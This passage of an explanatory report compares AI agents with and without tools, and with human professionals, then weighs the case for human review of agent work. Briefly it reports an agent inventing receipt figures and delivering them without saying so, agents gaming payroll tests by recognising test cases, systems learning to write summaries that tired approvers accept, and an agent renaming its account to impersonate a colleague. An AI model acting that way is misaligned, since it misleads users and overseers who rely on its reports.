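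Some of the loss may come from the order of the fields, which a developer could easily change. The tool prompt required the answer first and a brief explanation afterwards, whereas the plain-reasoning prompt required the working before the answer. Models do much of their calculating by writing out the steps, so steps written after the answer come too late to help.

There is better evidence that the models stopped too soon. About 70% of Qwen3-32B's errors with the calculator came from runs with too few successful tool steps to complete the computation. Zhang and colleagues then added a gate, a small program that checks whether the model is finishing early and, if so, makes it call the calculator again. On a held-out set of problems, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12%, and asking the model to reflect in words before the next call raised it to 74.88%. Both scores were still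 below the 82.64% it reached by plain reasoning without the calculator. For Qwen3-32B, the gate recovered only about a fifth of the loss from adding the calculator.

In another arm, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model typed in. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24%, below its 90.72% with plain reasoning. This setup could itself have caused errors, so the lower score doesn't prove that calling even a perfect tool does harm. A model working on Natalia's clips might ask for half of 48 and receive 72, the answer to the whole problem. If it takes 72 as the figure for May and adds April's 48, it ends with 120.

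All three models date from 2025, and two are small. They also hardly need a calculator for school maths. Qwen3-32B got only 8.6% of the problems wrong by plain reasoning, so the calculator could correct few answers but could spoil many. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points. The study shows that a correct and relevant tool can make a capable model worse, but a company can't assume that its own agent loses 15 points whenever it calls a tool.

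### Tools that repeat what the model can do

Zhang and colleagues attribute the calculator's small benefit to capability overlap, meaning that the models could already solve most of the problems it seemed to help with. They took the problems that each model solved with the working calculator but missed with the useless one, and counted how many it also solved by plain reasoning. The share was 89.6% for the smaller Qwen model, 94.0% for the larger Qwen model and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

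These percentages are less striking than they appear. Qwen3-32B solved 91.4% of all the problems by plain reasoning, so a random sample of them would show an overlap of about 91%. The comparison with the useless calculator also counts every recovery from a broken tool as a success for the working tool.

Of the 2,500 problems, Qwen3-32B solved 69 with the calculator that it had missed by plain reasoning, and missed 460 that it had solved. GPT-4.1-mini gained 55 and lost 408, and Qwen3-4B gained 117 and lost 951. Zhang and colleagues report what share of the errors made with the calculator were on problems the model also missed by plain reasoning, and these counts are calculated from that share. Some of the changes are chance, since a model rarely gives the same set of answers twice, but chance can't explain why the losses were about seven or eight times as large as the gains.

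In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open agents that write code to crop, enlarge or measure a picture while they reason about it. In one example, an agent had to say what a glove in a photo of street food was made of. It wrote code that only loaded and displayed the same photo, then answered. A model without tools got the answer right at once.

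Guo and colleagues ran two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with their tools and again with an instruction not to write code. They also trained a third model on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, with the tool calls removed. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by the agent without tools, the third model, or both. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Counting a success by either one raises these percentages, because two attempts allow more lucky guesses than one.

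The results for individual calls are more informative. The table covers only the questions on which the agent called a tool, and compares each answer with the one the same agent gave when it could not write code.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right both ways | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both ways | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with the tool | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without the tool | 9.4% | 4.0% |

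The tools introduced about as many wrong answers as they corrected. For DeepEyesV2, nearly one answer in five changed between right and wrong depending on whether the tool was available.

Guo and colleagues then tested which part of a tool call mattered. They took finished runs, deleted either the agent's code or the result, and let the agent answer again. On questions about real-world photos, when only the result was deleted, DeepEyesV2 got the same questions right and wrong as before 90.0% of the time. When only the code was deleted, the figure was 82.8%, no higher than with no tools at all. Writing the code seems to have affected its answers more than reading the output did, perhaps because the code serves as written reasoning. Thyme depended slightly more on the result.

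Tools helped DeepEyesV2 on some tests. Its score rose from 83.3% without tools to 88.1% with them on one set of questions about charts, and from 33.1% to 41.5% on a difficult set about crowded photos. It did worse with tools on some tests of reading text and of mathematics. Both agents are small by current standards, and telling them not to write code may have lowered their scores without tools, because they had not met that situation in training.

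In both the school maths and the image questions, the model already had everything it needed in the prompt or the picture, and the tool offered another way to process it. Before adding a tool, a developer can therefore run the model without it and check how many errors come from lacking something the tool supplies. If few do, the tool can do little to raise the score.

### Believing the tool over correct knowledge

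A model can call a tool correctly and then rely too heavily on the result. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 models a web search, a code interpreter and a file reader. They tested the models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that often require a search or an attached file, and on GPQA, 198 graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer by searching the web.

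| Model | GAIA, no tools | GAIA, tools | GPQA, no tools | GPQA, tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.8% | 15.2% | 44.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.1% | 20.6% | 53.5% | 47.0% |

The same tools more than doubled the scores on one test and lowered them on the other. Żywot and colleagues read individual runs and found two ways in which using a tool had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one, the model had the correct value of an identifier, but the search returned a different value, which the model used in its calculation. In the other, the search found nothing and the model reported insufficient information, although it had answered correctly from memory when it had no tools. The second mistake is easy to overlook because no tool returned anything false.

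Żywot and colleagues gave these mistakes as examples and did not count how often each occurred, so over-trust may explain only part of the fall. The fall was modest, at 10 questions for the smaller model and 13 for the larger, and it shrank when the models reasoned at length before acting. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B scored 61.1% on GPQA without tools and 60.1% with them, a difference of two questions. Qwen3-8B still lost 4.5 points.

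Reasoning may help partly because it stops the model from calling tools it doesn't need. In another version of the system, one copy of Qwen3-8B planned the work and passed each tool call to a helper. When the planner could reason first, tool calls on GPQA fell from 72 to 5 and the score rose from 42.4% to 58.6%. The system still searched when given a set of questions that required several linked searches.

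Telling a model to prefer its memory over search results would have helped with the identifier, but would do harm when a user asks for today's mortgage rate. A reviewer who sees only the final answer is unlikely to notice that a search result replaced the model's correct answer.

### Poor tools and strong models

Tools vary in quality, and a poor tool does the most harm to a model that was already doing well. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, compared two toolboxes on 15 tests of puzzles, mathematics, science, medicine and assistant tasks. The older toolbox has 13 tools. Their own toolbox, OpenTools, has 42, including specialised ones such as maze solvers. Outside programmers can contribute tools to it, along with tests for those tools. The table shows the results in a harness that alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

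| Tools | GPT-4o-mini, all tests | GPT-5-mini, all tests | GPT-5-mini, science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.16% | 73.49% | 80.20% |
| Older toolbox | 49.27% | 74.23% | 75.67% |
| OpenTools | 58.22% | 78.08% | 79.89% |

The older toolbox raised the average score of GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, by 7 points, but raised GPT-5-mini's by less than 1 point. All of GPT-5-mini's gain came from a text-only version of GAIA, a test whose answers often have to come from outside the model. Its score there rose from 21.41% without tools to 51.97% with the older toolbox. On the other 14 tests, the toolbox lowered its average from 77.2% to 75.8%. In two more elaborate harnesses, GPT-5-mini with the older toolbox scored lower than GPT-5-mini alone, even with GAIA included.

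OpenTools raised the average score in every harness, but not the score in every subject. On the science questions, GPT-5-mini did better with no tools than in any of the six combinations of harness and toolbox. The lowest-scoring combination got 69.48%, nearly 11 points below the model on its own. The Qwen3 models showed the same pattern on GPQA, one of the three science tests in this group.

Dang and colleagues attribute the advantage of OpenTools to more accurate and reliable tools, but their experiment can't separate that from having more tools. A maze solver, for example, helps with mazes because the older toolbox had none, however reliable its other tools were. They also picked the best subset of OpenTools for each task, while for the older toolbox they used selections that its developers had published. Both differences favour OpenTools. They don't undermine the finding that adding tools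 can help a weak model and hurt a strong one on the same work. A team that upgrades its model should therefore test its old tools again, because a tool that made up for the old model's weaknesses may lower the new model's score.

### Finding the right Skill among thousands

The Skills that Li and colleagues tested raised pass rates, but each task came with a few Skills chosen to suit it. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that some of these Skills nearly gave away the solution. For a task about finding days of flooding, the three Skills explained how to download the water levels, gave the web address of the flood thresholds and included code for counting the days. An office worker who asks an agent for help usually has no Skills so closely matched to the task.

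Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 Skills from public sources and repeated 84 of the tasks, three times each, under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Told to load the tailored Skills | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Tailored Skills at hand, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
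| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No Skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

The advantage Claude Opus 4.6 gained from Skills shrank from 20 points to 3. Part of that loss occurred even when Claude did not have to search for them. When it had the tailored Skills and could choose which to load, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. Adding a few irrelevant Skills cut that share to 31% and lowered the pass rate to 43.5%. An agent sees only a Skill's name and a short description until it opens the folder, so it can miss the one it needs.

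Having to search for Skills lowered scores further. The best search method that Liu and colleagues tried placed about two thirds of the tailored Skills among its first five results. When they removed the tailored Skills from the collection, Claude opened any Skill in only 16% of runs. Kimi and Qwen opened Skills more often and scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than they did without Skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant Skills can mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but these drops amount to about five and two runs out of 252, too few to be sure. There is much stronger evidence that nearly all the benefit of Skills was lost than that Skills did harm.

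An agent can recover some of the benefit by rewriting the Skills it finds. Liu and colleagues let each agent attempt the task, assess which Skills had helped and combine the useful parts into new Skills before starting again. With the tailored Skills in the collection, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2%. Without them, rewriting made no real difference (37.9%), since there was little worth combining. Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even with the tailored Skills available, perhaps because Kimi misidentified the useful ones.

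The collection was more useful on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 computing tasks not designed with Skills in mind. Claude passed 57.7% of them without Skills, 61.4% with Skills it had found and 65.5% after rewriting those Skills. Public Skills can therefore help when they cover the work. A firm with its own procedures is safer having someone who knows the work choose a few Skills and tell the agent to load them.

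### One model, two harnesses

The same tools can seem to help or hurt the same model, depending on the harness. Żywot and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, in two harnesses that offered the same search, code interpreter and file reader. In the first, the model called the tools itself and reread the whole conversation before each step. In the second, it passed each call to a helper and read only a short record of its plan and the steps so far. It scored 50.0% on GPQA without tools, 45.5% in the first harness and 58.6% in the second.

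Tools can't account for most of the 17 extra questions the model got right in the second harness, because it made only five tool calls across 198 questions. That result alone doesn't show that tools help with graduate-level science. The short record seems to have mattered more. When Żywot and colleagues removed it, the score fell to 50.5%, almost the same as with no tools. The harness also made a difference on tasks that do need tools. On the text-only version of GAIA, GPT-5-mini with OpenTools scored between 53.54% and 66.14%, depending on which of three harnesses Dang and colleagues used.

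A score "with tools" therefore applies to a particular combination of model, tools and harness. A hospital or bank that tests an agent in one harness and deploys it in another has not tested the system it is using, and needs to run the comparison again on its own work.

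## People and models compared on the same work

Most of the studies so far compared a model with itself, so they don't show whether a professional would have done the work better. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers gave models assignments that professionals had already completed. The best model in one study matched or beat the professionals on nearly half the tasks, but the best agent in the other did so on one project in forty.

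### Office work ranked by experts

The higher figure comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly computer-based occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For each one, they supplied the request, any reference files and the finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

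For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour. The models had tools. OpenAI's could search the web and run code, and Claude could create and analyse files. The experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as at least as good as the professional's, the highest share for any model. GPT-5 was more accurate, but Claude's documents looked better, so layout explains some of Claude's lead. Experts could guess the author from the style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so the grading was not perfectly blind.

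Some of the work that GPT-5 lost on was still usable. Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the professional. They preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings, found it usable but weaker than the professional's in nearly half, and called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%. The catastrophic results, about 3% of all these ratings, included mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, so that would be about two catastrophic results in every hundred tasks.

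GPT-5 could look at its own documents as images, but it did so only 15% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to inspect every page before submitting, the share rose to 97% and its win rate rose by 5 points.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and some later scores under GDPval's name measure something else. LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA* describes a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model can rank higher by beating other models, whether or not its work would match a professional's.

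### Whole projects judged as a client would

The lower figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The researchers collected 240 complete projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. In one, a client wants an existing engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone, and asks for a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

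The best agent, Manus, produced work that passed on 2.5% of the projects, mostly cheap ones that made up 1.2% of the total value. Across the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

The scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety says the top score doubles every three months. That pace can't last much longer because the scale ends at 100%.

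The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects changes to the harness as well as better models. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the original tests. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and an agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. The rise therefore doesn't show how much the model alone improved.

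### Why the two results differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings, web apps |
| Instructions | Detailed, with the full context | A client's brief and files |
| Graders | Experts who see unlabelled work | Trained evaluators who know which work is the freelancer's |
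| Average time per judgment | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

Project length is a weaker explanation than it appears. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and worse as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Models fail at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, and finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

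The kind of product probably matters more. The 2025 agents already matched freelancers on some sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts. They did badly on projects with many parts that must fit together, such as a 3D house that has to look consistent from every side. To check the house, an agent has to open the 3D file and move around in it, which is much harder than rereading a report.

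Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* argues that GDPval's detailed prompts make the models look more capable than they are, because real freelance briefs leave much unstated. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of less detail by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The contrast with freelance briefs is easy to exaggerate, though, since Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects whose brief and files contained enough information to finish the job.

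The standard of acceptance is harder to compare. Both tests require the model to match a professional, and the Remote Labor Index also requires work that a client would accept. Its evaluators know which version is the freelancer's, which could count against the agent, but they also spend far less time looking for hidden faults, which could help it. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. The higher figure is weak evidence of reliable grading because almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be a better test of the grading now that the best agent passes far more projects, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall.

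### Succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably

A pass rate of 41% may be useful to a freelancer who checks the work but useless to a client who doesn't. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses this difference with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon.

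METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 1. The model then has an 80% horizon of 2 hours and a 99% horizon of less than 5 minutes. An employer who hears that a model "can do a day's work" may picture the 8 hours, but if one failure in a hundred is the most the employer can accept, the model is ready for 5-minute tasks.

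How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the work. Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

On these tasks, the expert needed 404 minutes to do the work alone and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%. If the expert reviews its output and redoes the work when it falls short, the expected time is about 360 minutes, 44 fewer than working alone. GPT-4o had a win rate of only 12.5%, and using it would have made the expert slower. A win rate of 50% would reduce the expected time to about 316 minutes, and 80% would reduce it to about 194.

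Under supervision, a model that succeeds half the time already saves some work. Leaving it unsupervised saves the time spent on review, but no one catches its failures, and they compound when each task depends on the one before. In a chain of five tasks, a model that gets each one right half the time finishes the whole chain correctly about 3% of the time. At 80% per task, it does so about 33% of the time, which is still far too low for payroll.

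The formula does not account for the damage a catastrophic mistake could do, and it assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work. It also underestimates the model's usefulness in one respect, because an expert would often repair a weaker but usable report rather than start again.

Time horizons also don't carry over to every kind of work. They are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This holds fairly well in coding but not on the Remote Labor Index, so an architect can't apply a horizon measured on software tasks to floor plans.

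### How agents go about the work

Scores for finished work don't show how a model produced it. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 skilled workers and four agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They grouped the keystrokes and clicks into steps, such as cleaning the data or making the slides, and matched the people's steps to the agents'.

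At this level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, in almost exactly the same order, but they carried out those steps very differently. A person makes slides by dragging boxes in PowerPoint, while an agent writes a program that generates the file. Agents used programs for 93.8% of the work, even for design. When asked for a company's web page, one agent drew it as an image with Python commands and another wrote it in HTML.

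Writing code works well for editing a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows. It works less well for visual work such as a logo, because the agent may never look at the result, whereas a person who moves a heading over a photograph sees the overlap at once. Agents also work most easily in formats such as HTML, so they had to convert their output into the Word and PowerPoint files that people use, and the conversion often failed.

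The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. Some of their errors were ones a competent worker would seldom make. One agent had to copy figures from scanned receipts into a spreadsheet, which is easy for a person. It couldn't read the receipts, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another couldn't extract the figures from company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. That might have been harmless here because the reports were public, but a search wouldn't find a copy of a company's private accounts. Wang and colleagues suspect that training encourages fabrication when it rewards a model for delivering a result without checking how the model produced it.

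On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 for an agent running GPT-4o and $2.39 for one running Claude Sonnet 4. These prices are per attempt and don't include paying someone to check the agents' work for fabrications, such as invented receipts.

Wang and colleagues suggest dividing work into steps and giving agents the ones a program can do reliably. In one data task, the agent Manus got stuck looking for the right files. Once a person had gathered them, it finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

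About a quarter of the 48 workers chose to use AI tools. Those who used them for single steps were 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower. The slowdown is weak evidence, because only a quarter of the AI users, or about three people, handed over the whole task, and they may have been less skilled to begin with.

### Where each is stronger

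Models produce a first version faster than people do. GPT-5 completed GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, not counting review time. Some of the newest models produce better work but lose part of that speed. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on a different set of tests. Other models now need fewer turns. GPT-6 Astra took 24 per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

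Models are also strong at calculation once they have the right tool. The PHREEQC simulator roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on the geochemistry questions. No chemists took that test, but they would also use a tool for these calculations.

Models often produce inconsistent work. Kraishan's repeated runs of the same task ended differently more than a third of the time, and on the Remote Labor Index, 14.8% of the agents' work contained files that contradicted one another. Professionals vary too. GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so a single expert's opinion is an imperfect standard.

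People seem better at noticing what the instructions leave out. When Wang and colleagues asked for a company web page, two of the three human workers made it fit phones and tablets as well as laptops without being told to, but none of the agents did. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with GPT-5's trouble with shortened prompts.

The best-measured advantage people have over models is in judging whether finished work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens an agent's work in the proper programs and rates whether a client would accept it. The developers adjusted the judge until its ratings matched those of human evaluators on older models, then tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

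One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why this work is hard to judge. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to discover this. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help a developer choose between two agents, but a client can't rely on it to decide whether to pay for the work.

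### Advantages that people have lost since 2024

In 2024, professionals generally wrote better reports than any model. GPT-4o, released that year, won only 12.5% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals. By 2025, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale work when the task was self-contained and the instructions were complete. Agents also matched freelancers on some sound effects, logos and advertisements that year.

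People also lost much of their lead in learning unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that no leading model reached 1% when the benchmark launched, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness in September 2026. It scored 99.9% in a harness that kept its hidden reasoning between calls. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as a person. Astra's shortfall in the standard harness therefore seems to come largely from losing its hidden reasoning between calls.

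Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that a model could replace a professional, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Neither test includes talking to the client, for example, which is how a freelancer finds out what the client really wants. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research institute. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, but none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

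## The arguments for and against removing the human check

GDPval's time formula assumes an expert who always recognises bad work. Real reviewers miss some errors and sometimes wrongly change output that was already right. The drawbacks of a human check can therefore outweigh its benefits, and the case for keeping it depends partly on how accurate the reviewers are.

### When a review pays for itself

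Suppose an agent proposes changes to employees' pay and a clerk reviews each one. The agent errs with probability *p*. The clerk catches and repairs a share *d* of the errors but spoils a share *f* of the correct changes. A wrong payment costs *L*, whoever caused it, and each review costs *c*. Review pays when

*p* · *d* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *L* + *c*

The left side is the average loss the clerk prevents. The right side is the average loss the clerk causes, plus the cost of the clerk's time.

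Suppose the clerk catches 60% of errors but spoils 2% of correct changes, a wrong payment costs $1,000, and a review costs $20. If the agent errs on 10% of changes, the clerk prevents an average of $60 in losses per change and causes $18 by spoiling correct ones. After the $20 review cost, this saves $22 per change. If the agent errs on only 2%, the clerk prevents $12 in losses and causes $19.60, so with the same review cost, the check loses $27.60 per change. Review now loses money because the improved agent leaves fewer errors for the clerk to catch.

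When the agent's error rate is 2%, higher stakes make this clerk's review more harmful, because he causes more damage than he prevents and *L* multiplies both. At $10,000 per wrong payment, review loses $96 per change. The clerk does net harm at any stakes once the agent's error rate falls below *f* / (*d* + *f*), or about 3.2%. High-stakes payments need a better reviewer. One who caught 90% of errors and spoiled 0.5% of correct changes would save $111 per change at $10,000 per wrong payment.

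The answer also depends on what happens when the clerk rejects a correct change. The calculation so far applies if the clerk replaces the correct figure with a wrong one. If the clerk can only send the change back for a second look, a wrongful rejection causes a delay. In the last column of the table, that delay costs $50.

| Agent's error rate | Cost of a wrong payment | Net saving if the clerk can spoil a change | Net saving if the clerk can only delay it |
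|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $1,000 | $22.00 | $39.10 |
| 2% | $1,000 | −$27.60 | −$8.98 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $400.00 | $579.10 |
| 2% | $10,000 | −$96.00 | $99.02 |

When rejection only delays a change, review becomes more worthwhile as mistakes cost more, even if the agent is good. For an agent with a 2% error rate, review by the same mediocre clerk breaks even once a wrong payment costs about $1,750. A company with imperfect reviewers can therefore gain a good deal by letting them hold a change but not rewrite it.

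Similar arithmetic applies to automatic checks. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) splits each of the clerk's two rates into two steps. To be useful, a check has to flag an error and then repair it, and a false alarm does harm only if the attempted repair breaks something.

### Errors in long tasks

If a task requires all *n* steps to succeed and each does so with probability *r*, the chance of completing the task is *r*^*n*, as with the last section's chain of five tasks. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

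Compounding errors are a common argument for putting a person inside the chain, but the errors a poor checker introduces compound too. If the clerk who spoils 2% of correct work reviewed each of those 100 steps, the share of correct steps would fall from 99% to 97.6%, and the chance of an error-free run from 37% to 9%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no one repairs them. Ord (2025) applied the same assumption to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* An agent with a 50% chance of finishing an hour-long task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour one. This pattern fitted METR's data well, and Ord took it as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

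Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his newer view that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", and objects that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this. If half of all tasks carried a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carried 10%, an agent would finish about 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step ones. If every task carried the same constant risk, 63% success at ten steps would imply only 39% at twenty. The risk therefore seems to fall as a task goes on, although it never changes within any task. Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations, but Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

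The assumption that steps fail independently can be wrong in either direction. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made an error on 3.1% of steps after a correct step and on 8.9% of steps after an error. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks attempted alone. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of chains of twenty subtasks, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because the grader skipped some intermediate results.

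Repairing errors makes a large difference on long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a run that can be clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond saving. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. The rates are invented, but the example shows why long tasks need a way to find errors before they do lasting damage. It does not address whether a person or a program should do this.

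### The case for automatic checks

In GDPval, experts took far longer to review a piece of work than GPT-5 took to produce it, so a company that runs many agents and has people approve every result can work only as fast as its reviewers. But part of the delay comes from approving too many small steps, and reviewing a finished batch of related changes takes less time.

People who check a model's work also get tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. Breaks and rotation help, but they raise the cost of each review.

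A good verifier, by contrast, checks every item at almost no cost, so *c* in the review formula is close to zero. If the verifier also rarely rejects correct work, even a modest catch rate makes the check worthwhile. It can also find errors that the agent cannot see. Dastidar describes an agent that writes spreadsheet formulas through software that cannot calculate them, so the agent never sees the results. A separate program recalculates the sheet, and a small model compares the values with what the user asked for. This check is useful because it uses a different method from the one that produced the formula, whereas an agent that rereads its own formula may repeat its mistake.

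A verifier's weakness is that it misses the same errors every time. Payroll tests that leave out night shifts, for example, will miss underpaid night shifts every month. Several tired clerks would miss more errors in total, but they would be less likely to all miss the same one.

### Scores, irreversible actions and responsibility

A perfect score can also hide a failure that the agent created. An agent rewarded for passing payroll tests can pass them by correcting the overtime rule, or by writing code that recognises the employees in the tests and returns the expected figures. The longer the agent runs unattended, the more chances it has to find the second solution.

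Developers can make tests harder to game by keeping some of them hidden from the agent. Human approval can be gamed too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that if training counts approval as success, a system may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. A person's main advantage over a test is noticing things that nobody thought to test for, such as a cleaner's payslip for $90,000. To do that, the person has to look at the payslip itself, since the agent's summary may not mention the problem.

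Some errors matter more because no one can reverse them. Wang and colleagues write that "a sent message stays sent". In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

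Retrying can do further damage. If a bank makes a payment but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action's external effect in 53% of trials.

Engineers can make many of these actions safer without adding a person. In another test that Wang and colleagues cite, giving every request a unique reference, so that the receiving system could recognise repeats, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. A company can also cap daily payments or release them after a delay. The irreversible actions that remain are good candidates for human approval, because holding a payment only delays it, while a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. Higher stakes favour review in such cases, but approval is a poor fit when waiting also does irreversible harm, as when a system has seconds to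 block a fraud.

Even a system that never made a mistake would need someone to set its goals. For example, a company can pay disputed overtime at once and recover any excess later, which puts the risk on the company, or withhold the money until it has checked, which puts the risk on the staff. No test can determine which policy is right. An employee who loses money also needs a person who can explain the decision and correct it.

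The need for accountability is a strong reason to keep a person in charge but a weak reason to have someone review every item. The head of payroll can choose the policy, set the agent's limits and answer for the results without approving each payment. Adding a clerk who must approve 500 changes a day may blur responsibility, because the clerk takes the blame for changes that no one could have checked properly.

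### A line at full autonomy

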